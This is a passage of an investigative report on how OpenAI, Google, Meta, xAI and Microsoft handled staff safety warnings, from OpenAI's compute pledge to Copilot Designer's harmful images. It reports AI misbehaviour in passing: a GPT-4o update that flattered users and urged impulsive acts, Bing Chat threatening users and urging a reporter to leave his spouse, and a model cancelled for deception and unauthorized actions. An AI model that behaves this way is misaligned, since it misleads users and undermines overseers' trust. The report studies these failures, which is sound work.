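To compare the schedules, let C be the amount of work that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do in one year. If the pledge was a budget to spend over four years, the team would get 0.05C a year, or 0.2C in total. If OpenAI meant to set aside a fifth of its chips for the team for four years, the team would get 0.2C a year, or 0.8C in total, which is four times as much. The third schedule has the same total as the first, but 0.14C to 0.17C of it would not arrive until the final year.

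All of these amounts are fixed, while OpenAI's stock of chips was growing. Suppose the stock starts at C and doubles every year. After t years it is C × 2^t, so a yearly allocation of 5% of C is 5% ÷ 2^t of the stock. That is 2.5% after one year and 1.25% after two. The table shows the same calculation for each schedule.

| Yearly allocation | Share of fleet, July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
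|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of C every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of C every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 2% of C for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.75% |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% |

Faster growth would make the later shares even smaller. "Secured" may also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the early shares larger. But under any of these schedules, OpenAI promised much less than a permanent fifth of its compute, which is how a casual reader might have understood the promise.

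According to Kahn's sources, the team was asking for more compute, which weakens the case for a back-loaded schedule. Such a schedule had some logic, because the team planned to build an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterward. A new group of a few dozen people might also have struggled to use a fifth of the company's chips in its first year.

### The New Yorker's figure and the Musk trial

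A more specific figure appeared in April 2026, when Tech Brew, a business newsletter, summarized a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If the figure came from counting chips, it probably overstates the team's share of computing power, because older chips generally do less work.

If the figure is a share of all the compute OpenAI had when it dissolved the team, it can be compared with the schedules. Ten months of growth at the assumed rate would have brought the total to about 1.8C, so 1% to 2% of it would be roughly 1.8% to 3.6% of C. That is far below a 20% allocation and clearly below a 5% one, but it would satisfy the schedule that left most of the compute for the fourth year. The New Yorker's number therefore supports what Kahn's sources said about how little the team received, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke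 the pledge as written. Tech Brew's summary does not explain how the magazine got the number, and some of the magazine's sources may also have spoken to Kahn.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, might have produced sworn testimony about the figure. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," SecurityWeek reported. She quickly stopped Musk's lawyer when he tried to raise the New Yorker article while questioning Altman, according to Tech Brew.

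Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified about safety staff and, Piedmont Exedra reports, described a company growing less focused on research and more on commercial products. On cross-examination, OpenAI's side stressed that developing AI takes enormous computing power. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." This supports Leike's general complaint about priorities, but Piedmont Exedra's account of the testimony includes no figure for anyone's share of compute, so it adds no evidence about the 20%. Campbell's account also places the end of the superalignment team in late 2024, but Kahn's date of May 2024 is more reliable because Kahn reported it as it happened.

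### OpenAI's replies

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike on May 18, 2024. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model." They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development, with a tight feedback loop, more than theoretical approaches to making much more powerful future models safe. They did not deny that the team had been short of compute.

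Their reply suggests a reasonable argument against quotas, which is that each project should compete for compute on its merits. A company's leaders learn over time which research is working, and a promise made in July may look like a poor use of chips by the following spring. A team with a guaranteed fifth of the compute has less reason to drop weak experiments, and it leaves less for other researchers, including those testing the next release for dangerous behavior.

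At OpenAI, the executives who judged the merits of requests for computing power also had products to launch. A product can show results within a quarter or two, while research on controlling systems that don't exist yet may take years to show any. A quota protects that research from leaders' impatience, which is presumably why a company would announce one. The sources' remark about Sutskever's influence also suggests that allocations depended partly on who was asking. And OpenAI had used the pledge to recruit, in an announcement that invited researchers and engineers to apply. If its leaders later decided the quota was a mistake, they could have told the team and the public that they were withdrawing it.

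On July 22, 2024, five senators asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). If not, they asked for the actual percentage. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold the promise, NDTV reported. Altman then posted that the company had committed at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" and that it had said so the previous July.

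Altman was partly right. The 2023 announcement left room for other teams, so OpenAI never strictly promised the whole 20% to Leike and Sutskever's group. But the announcement reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment, and it described work on misuse, bias and the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. Under Altman's version, OpenAI could count all of that additional work toward the 20%. It could perhaps even count the monitoring of its own models that it expanded in 2026, though that system's 20% overhead is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

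### Whether OpenAI broke the promise

OpenAI almost certainly refused the team compute that it asked for and gave it far less than 20% while it existed. Leike's signed statement, Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's figure all support this, and OpenAI's leaders have redefined the pledge without disputing the shortage. This doesn't establish that the company broke the pledge as written, because the four years run until July 2027. If OpenAI's fleet has doubled every year, the entire 0.2C would take at most 2.5% of it during the final year, so the company could have given the problem no compute for three years and still meet the narrowest reading of the pledge.

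That reading is too generous a test of how leaders treated their staff. Researchers who joined the team in 2023 had good reason to expect substantial compute while they worked there, and a promise that OpenAI can keep three years after dissolving the team was not much use to them. The episode therefore fits agreement without means, even though it may not have been a literal breach. The leaders' motives are harder to establish. They may have doubted the research, wanted the chips for products, or faced a shortage that hurt every team about equally. OpenAI has not published its quarterly compute allocations for 2023 and 2024, which would largely settle the question if compared with what each team had requested.

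## Launches and decisions made against staff advice

Establishing that leaders overruled a staff warning requires evidence that they had heard it. The public record often includes the warning and the launch but very little about what happened in between.

A warning can fail in several ways. It may never reach the person who decides. A manager may edit or downgrade it on the way up, so that the decider rejects something milder than what staff wrote. Or the decider may hear it in full and either judge that other things matter more or give it no thought. These failures call for different remedies. A chief executive who never heard a warning needs better reporting lines, but one who weighed it carefully may have misjudged it. The best evidence that leaders weighed a warning is something they did about it before going ahead, such as preparing a backup plan or adding a safeguard. Reasons they give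 afterward are weaker evidence.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI has published its own account of one launch that overrode staff advice. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training, which rewards a model for answers that score well on several measures. OpenAI had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

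Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check." Some of these testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company gave more weight to the favorable test results and user feedback than to the testers' impressions, and it launched the update. A week later, it wrote that this was "the wrong call."

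This is the clearest case of leaders weighing a warning and deciding against it, because OpenAI admits that it knew of the testers' unease and explains why it went ahead. But this is OpenAI's own account, and a tester who argued hard for a delay might describe events differently. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the testers' remarks among the signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That is fair in hindsight, but a feeling that something is slightly off is a weak reason to stop a launch, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. With a sycophancy test, the testers might have backed up their unease with a result that managers would have found harder to set aside.

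OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company had overruled its testers on Thursday and accepted their view by the following Tuesday, but only after the public had tried the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned users who set out to do harm. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgment, even when trials with users look good.

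At least part of this seems to have lasted. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later because of deception and unauthorized actions, which are behavioral problems. But the researchers had test results by then, so the cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would stop a launch because of unease alone.

### Safety tests on a deadline

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, testers compressed the new catastrophic-risk evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal article. The company sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests had begun. Staff expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that leaders treated the company's much-publicized safety procedure as an afterthought, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

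A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a milder account, saying that a week was enough for the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed." In April the representative had discussed the tight schedule with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held practice runs and lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

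If the representative's account is right, leaders considered the concern about time and kept the date anyway. The backup plan is good evidence that they took the concern seriously, since it let them meet the deadline without releasing a model that had failed. The plan would have helped much less if a hurried test had missed a danger or a result had taken a month to understand. The representative had some reason to defend the process but also admitted it had faults, recalling that the team had said afterward, "Let's not do it again."

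Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testing periods had become shorter (reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had days to examine new models, compared with several months before. Some people testing o3, a model built for complex reasoning, had less than a week before the planned release, and one o3 tester called the new pace "reckless." GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

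OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." Automation could explain much of the difference in testing time. GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for, and rerunning a test may take hours even if it took weeks to develop. But automated tests mostly detect dangers that someone has already thought of, and testers of a more capable model also need time to find new ones.

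The article's sources had other complaints that automation doesn't address. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models, for example on virology data, to learn how much harm a determined person could do with them. But it had done so only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini includes such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said there was no agreed way to do this kind of testing and that its own methods were the best available.

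The company had also run safety tests on "checkpoints," intermediate versions of a model that it kept improving before release. It said these were "basically identical" to the final product. That may be true of most checkpoints, but two weeks later the update that made its model flatter users showed that several individually harmless changes could combine to alter a model's behavior.

OpenAI's leaders probably overrode staff objections when they shortened testing periods in 2025, but the evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o. The eight people told a reporter about their concerns, and it isn't clear how many had told their managers. The leaders knew that employees had complained about a rushed schedule the year before, because the company had promised to do better. But that promise concerned the preparedness team's own evaluations, and the tightest deadlines of 2025 may have applied to other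 testers.

### The risk evaluation of Google's Bard

The main dispute at Google is over what happened to a warning on its way to senior leaders. The company opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Employees who tried Bard before the launch were often scathing. One called it "a pathological liar." Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

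In February an employee posted a note in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong. The note had so many readers that some senior managers probably knew how staff felt. But no specific person had to answer it, so it is weak evidence of what the people who approved the launch had considered.

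The formal warning about Bard came from Google's responsible innovation group, which Jen Gennai led and which upheld the company's AI principles. In December, after Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Gennai told the group that it might have to compromise to speed up launches. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and they would still need 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness. In March, the group's reviewers wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard might do harm and was not yet ready for release. Gennai overruled them, according to people who knew about the episode and spoke to Bloomberg.

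Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

Both accounts could be true, because Gennai could have added risks to the list while dropping the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready. That would have downgraded the warning, since the senior leaders would have known more about the hazards but less about what the reviewers wanted them to do. If the conclusion did reach the leaders, they weighed it and disagreed.

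Most likely, the senior leaders weighed a warning that Gennai had already softened. The safeguards and disclaimers suggest that the leaders considered at least some of the risks, and both sides agree that the reviewers' evaluation was changed before it reached them. Comparing the reviewers' version with the one the leaders received would settle the matter.

Some Google employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. A fair number of the complaints were about poor quality, which isn't necessarily dangerous, but advice that could kill a diver is a safety problem. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams applying its principles.

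The same employees described conditions in which many warnings would never have been written down. Two of them said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products. Others said managers had told safety staff not to obstruct the new AI tools or try to get them cancelled.

### Meta's companion chatbots

In early 2024, Meta released chatbots that users could treat as companions, including romantic ones. New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over harm to children, obtained employees' emails and messages, and a court filing made some of them public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes several internal disputes, and staff did not lose all of them.

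In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic AI companions that were under 18, writing that such a product was not "advisable or defensible." Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have taken their side. In a message the next month, an employee relayed his view that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance and that at least younger teenagers should not get explicit conversations. But Meta did not make the rule on underage characters work. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualized underage characters among the company's chatbots.

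Staff had less success with parental controls. In March 2024 an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the executives in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Employees also discussed work on romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether the company wanted its products "to be known for" that.

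The messages are good evidence that staff asked for parental controls and that the executives running the product turned them down. The evidence against Zuckerberg himself is less direct, because the documents cited in the filing include nothing he wrote, and executives sometimes cite the boss's wishes to end an argument. But according to a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasize choice and "non-censorship." This suggests that he knew what staff were proposing and preferred something looser, so the refusal of parental controls probably belongs among the cases where leaders weighed a warning and rejected it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and pointed to Zuckerberg's instructions on explicit chatbots and underage characters.

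In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child. Senator Markey noted in a letter to the company that its legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had reportedly approved the document. Leaders apparently did not need to overrule the staff responsible for stopping such a rule, because some of them had approved it. Meta said the approval had been a mistake and that it was changing its policies.

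Meta later adopted much of what the objectors had asked for. In January 2026 it announced that it would keep teenagers away from its chatbot characters until a new version with parental controls was ready, although they could still use its general assistant, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. By October, two and a half years after employees had complained of losing the argument, it was extending parental supervision tools to its Meta AI app worldwide, as MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. The staff's advice probably deserves little credit for these changes, because journalists and members of Congress had intervened in the meantime and there had been a trial.

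Two months before Meta extended those tools, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, in New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated August 6. Under the order, adults may not use the chatbots to simulate such interactions with minors. The judge observed that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order covers only New Mexico and that Meta plans to appeal.

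### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it. On February 10, 2026, the user killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school.

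The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI staff had debated warning police about a mass shooter's ChatGPT conversations before the incident, and the outlets that relayed the story differ on who decided against it. Christian, in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, writes that employees urged leaders to warn the police and that leaders chose not to. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* also attributes the decision to management. Fortune (2026) reports that the employees who debated the question decided against it themselves, in which case they settled their own disagreement and nobody above them overruled them. An override is more likely, because the other two accounts are more specific about who wanted what, but all three depend on the Journal's report.

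If managers did make the decision, they appear to have weighed the warning. OpenAI said the account did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, which was "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others." The threshold had a reasonable purpose, since most people who write about violence never commit any, and reporting them all would expose many harmless users to the police. But a rule that requires imminent danger will nearly always exclude a warning that comes eight months early. The employees who wanted to call the police were in effect objecting to the rule as well as to its use in this case.

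By February 26, OpenAI had said that its recent policy changes would have sent the messages to the police, and had promised further steps in response to the Canadian government, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient," according to DW. Altman was apologizing on behalf of the company, so the letter doesn't establish that he took part in the decision or heard about the account at the time.

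### Complaints from xAI

The allegations against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are more sweeping than those against OpenAI or Google, but the evidence is thinner. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI." *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* reports that another told The Verge that Musk was trying to make Grok, the company's chatbot, "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. By then people had used Grok to create more than a million sexualized images, some of them deepfakes of real women and minors. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a former employee blames Grok's sexual material partly on xAI letting its safety team go, and says little review of the models remained.

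Musk answered that everyone's job is safety, according to the headline of MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. A company can reasonably make its engineers responsible for the safety of what they build, but they also need time for that work and some authority to delay a release. Musk seemed more concerned with speed that week. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) describes a meeting in which he told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." The day before, Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led research and safety efforts, had announced his departure. But Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reports that Ba thanked Musk publicly, so his exit is not evidence of a safety dispute.

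If the two former employees described the leadership's attitude accurately, Musk would probably have ignored warnings, but they didn't identify a particular warning that he received and rejected. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes more specific claims in a lawsuit. He says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety as it developed Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports Kim's claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety.

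By Kim's account, his supervisors heard the warning and ignored it, and the leaders may never have received it. If so, the supervisors overrode the warning and the reporting channel above them failed. This is only one party's account so far, but the case could produce internal messages, as New Mexico's suit against Meta did, that might show how far up the complaints went.

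## Microsoft's handling of warnings about Bing Chat and Copilot Designer

Microsoft built its search chatbot, Bing Chat, and its image generator, Copilot Designer, on models that OpenAI had trained. A fault in either product could come from OpenAI's model or from Microsoft's use of it, so each company could refer complaints to the other. The early warnings about Bing Chat came from OpenAI and from a user in India. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, raised the warnings about Copilot Designer and spent three months taking them to almost everyone who might have acted on them.

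### The test in India

Microsoft began testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, using models older than GPT-4. The next year, it agreed with OpenAI on how to review more capable models. Microsoft says the Deployment Safety Board's processes date to 2021 and that models reaching certain capability thresholds are reviewed before their first release. It lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

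In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, reportedly before any such review. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, then did nothing to stop a wider release.

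Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told the Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker investigation of April 2026, though it may have come much earlier, soon after the Times story. Kokotajlo was right about the model and Shaw was wrong. Shaw's mistake may have been honest, since Microsoft had also run Sydney in India on older models and a spokesperson may not have known about every version.

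The confirmation that Madhyamam describes covers the model but not the missing approval, so the lack of approval is less certain. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the breach had been "kind of completely ignored." *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes the test as unapproved and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about it. Reporters from three news organizations gave the same account, so Microsoft probably did skip the review, although the reporters may have relied on some of the same former employees.

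OpenAI's role is less clear. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff objected to a proposal and nobody told their leaders that Microsoft was going ahead.

Microsoft also received a warning from the public on November 23, 2022, when a user in India complained on its support forum that Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the replies but found that they resembled what other users received the following February. The date fits the GPT-4 test, but an older version of Sydney might have produced the replies. In either case, if anyone responsible for the launch read the post, they had more than two months' warning that the chatbot could become hostile to users.

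### OpenAI's advice and the February launch

OpenAI gave further advice in early 2023, as Microsoft prepared to offer the chatbot more widely. That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it more." HKCERT, which relays the report, adds that OpenAI suggested moving more slowly. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing* gives the same account but also draws on the Journal, so it isn't independent support.

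This warning came from a partner, so it is a different kind of evidence from an employee's objection. OpenAI had trained the model and probably understood its weaknesses better than anyone at Microsoft, whose internal AI team had only limited access to OpenAI's technology, according to the Journal's sources. OpenAI also didn't have to fear dismissal. But it had released ChatGPT two months before Bing Chat and would have faced less competition if Microsoft had moved more slowly. The Journal's sources described the partnership as tense, and by June people at OpenAI knew how the launch had gone, so they had reason to remember their advice as firmer than it was.

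If, as Shaw's statement indicates, a joint review body approved the early 2023 release, OpenAI's representatives presumably could have delayed it. They may have decided that the model was safe enough even if more training would have improved it, or the people who urged caution may not have been the reviewers. The advice may also have been a suggestion that nobody expected to be binding. Microsoft did override it in the ordinary sense of the word, but this is weak evidence about how the company treats its own staff.

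Microsoft launched Bing Chat in a limited preview on February 7, 2023. It confirmed only the following month that the chatbot had run on GPT-4 from the start (Fortune, 2023). In long conversations the chatbot could become hostile or strange. It called a student who had published its hidden instructions a threat to its integrity, and it urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, to leave his spouse.

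Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and made the chatbot end a session if someone asked about its feelings. Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model and produce an unintended tone. It later raised the limit in stages to 30 exchanges.

Publicity almost certainly prompted these limits, which followed soon after Roose's conversation appeared. They were simple enough that Microsoft could have had them in place on the first day. When reporters asked about the earlier tests, the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020" and that the results had informed its work on the new Bing. The statement was accurate about 2020, but it left out the far more relevant test of GPT-4 itself only months before the launch. If the results of that test reached the people planning the release,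 they did not lead to a cap on conversation length.

OpenAI had recommended more training, but Microsoft capped the length of conversations instead. This was a sensible emergency measure, since ending conversations before the model began to misbehave made the worst behavior less likely. The change was roughly in line with OpenAI's warning, but Microsoft made it because users had encountered the problem themselves.

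### Shane Jones's reports

Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested image generators on his own initiative. Around the start of December 2023, he found what he considered a way around some of the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Copilot Designer. He told his managers, and within two weeks he had gone outside the company to find someone who would act on the problem. This account draws on *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter to Microsoft's board with his earlier letters attached, as well as GeekWire's reporting and *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024).

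| Date | Where Jones took his concerns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | His managers, then Microsoft's security incident system | The security team closed the case the same day and suggested OpenAI's website |
| December 9 | OpenAI's website | Jones received no reply |
| December 14 | A public LinkedIn letter to OpenAI's board | Jones deleted it after a demand from Microsoft's legal department |
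| January 30, 2024 | Three members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | Senate committee staff met him in February |
| February 14 | An internal forum for reaching senior leaders | The post drew over 70,000 views, but the product stayed available |
| March 6 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a committee of Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed receipt; Microsoft blocked some prompts within two days |

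The first report failed because the security team watched for threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts. In its closing note, the team wrote, "This report doesn't seem to be impacting any of the above." That was probably right, since a flaw that lets people make violent pictures doesn't threaten the company's network. But nobody seems to have told Jones which team was responsible for such flaws.

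Jones also tried Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. By his account, its reporting address forwarded messages to five employees, and people who wrote to it received no tracking number or deadline for an answer. A senior leader responsible for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not pass reports about the product on to the product team.

After Jones wrote to Congress, Microsoft said it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that he use them before going public. Jones answered by quoting the security team's note, which is good evidence that he had used at least one. Microsoft then added that it had encouraged him to report to OpenAI because the flaw was in OpenAI's product, and that a senior product leader had also passed on his report. Microsoft's statement supports much of Jones's story, including that he was sent elsewhere. It also suggests that his December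 report got further than he knew, since OpenAI said it had investigated immediately.

Both companies said the technique did not get past their safety systems. Jones had written on December 14 that the flaw was still there. Without details of the technique, outsiders can't tell who was right. The technique may have defeated one layer of protection while another caught the resulting images.

### The deleted letter

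In a letter posted on LinkedIn, Jones urged OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL-E 3 until the company had reviewed it thoroughly and probably retrained it. He told his managers about the letter because Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board. His manager soon called to say that the legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain by email. Jones deleted it, and says he asked repeatedly for the explanation over the following month but did not receive it.

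Deleting the letter protected the product's reputation more than it protected users, because the letter did not explain how to exploit the security flaw. It said that the flaw existed, that it allowed violent images, and that OpenAI should withdraw the model. Microsoft said it wanted to "validate and test his concerns" before he escalated them publicly. That fits a custom in security research, where researchers usually give the maker time to repair a flaw before publishing it, so that attackers don't learn of it first. But Microsoft's lawyers may have reacted to the word "vulnerability" without considering how little the letter disclosed.

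Jones later wrote that he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed the letter to OpenAI's directors. He asked Microsoft's board to investigate whether the legal department had interfered with those directors. The conflict of interest he described was real, because OpenAI's directors governed a nonprofit whose charter put humanity's interests first, while Microsoft was selling products based on the model Jones wanted the directors to suspend. With the deletion, Microsoft restricted what an employee could say before it had settled his complaint. Jones still had his job when he wrote to Microsoft's board in March.

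### The images and the blocked prompts

By early 2024 Jones was more concerned about what Copilot Designer drew in normal use than about the original flaw. The prompt "car accident" produced a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. A request for teenagers playing a game of assassins with assault rifles produced many realistic pictures of armed children. The prompt "pro choice" produced demons about to eat an infant, and other images showed underage drinking and drug use. Jones sent the board a link to more than 200 examples.

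The evidence for these claims is much stronger than the evidence for the disputed flaw. CNBC, which first reported the March letters, managed to make similar images, according to Windows Central. OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2023 safety document for DALL-E 3 that harmless prompts could occasionally lead an early version to produce suggestive images, especially of women. Microsoft's statement that Jones's technique did not bypass its filters did not address this complaint, which concerned prompts like "car accident" from people who weren't trying to bypass them.

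Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. When the company declined, he suggested that it at least add warnings and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+." He told the FTC in a letter that Microsoft did neither and kept advertising the tool for "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." He asked the FTC to help educate the public, particularly parents and teachers, about the risks. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to comment further.

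By March 8, two days after the letters became public, Microsoft had blocked the prompts "pro choice," "pro life" and "four twenty," slang for cannabis. The tool also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that Microsoft told CNBC it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place."

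The fixes arrived within two days of CNBC's report, which suggests that press coverage prompted them. Jones had described the "pro choice" and assault-rifle images in his internal post three weeks earlier, and he wrote there that he had already reported the rifles. Engineers might have been working on these prompts all along, but the timing would then be quite a coincidence. His objection still mattered, because his months of testing gave CNBC most of what it had to report.

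Microsoft had responded to bad publicity in this way before. OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) records that the company blocked certain terms in Bing's image generator in November 2023, after people used it to make offensive pictures with Disney's branding. Four months later, Disney characters were still among the problems The Decoder listed. Users can usually find another way to make a picture when a word is blocked.

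Blocking prompts is even less suited to Jones's main complaint, that innocent prompts sometimes produce sexualized images. To solve this by blocking prompts, Microsoft would have to ban "car accident" and many other ordinary phrases. Otherwise, it has to check the finished picture or retrain the model. The Decoder found that violent car-crash scenes still got through after the March changes. The new blocks also prevented people from making ordinary posters for either side of the abortion debate.

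Better filters might have dealt with much of what worried Jones. In his December letter he had argued that "It is not sufficient to add content filtering to a dangerous model" after training. But in March he told O'Brien that ChatGPT, which used the same image model, already had safeguards against many of Copilot Designer's faults. OpenAI said it checked every generated image before showing it to the user. These safeguards weaken the case for withdrawing DALL-E 3 everywhere, but they make Microsoft's position harder to defend, since its partner had shown that stronger protection was possible. Microsoft could have suspended its own tool while it added similar safeguards, much as Google had just stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, though Google too acted after a public outcry.

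Microsoft therefore acted on some of Jones's complaints but rejected his main request. The reported changes in March did not include withdrawing the tool or changing its age rating. A new rating would have required almost no engineering, so technical difficulty can't explain the refusal. A more likely reason is that a "Mature 17+" label would have contradicted the advertising and discouraged schools from using the tool, but Microsoft did not address the rating in its public replies to Jones.

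## Iterative deployment and competition as reasons for overruling staff

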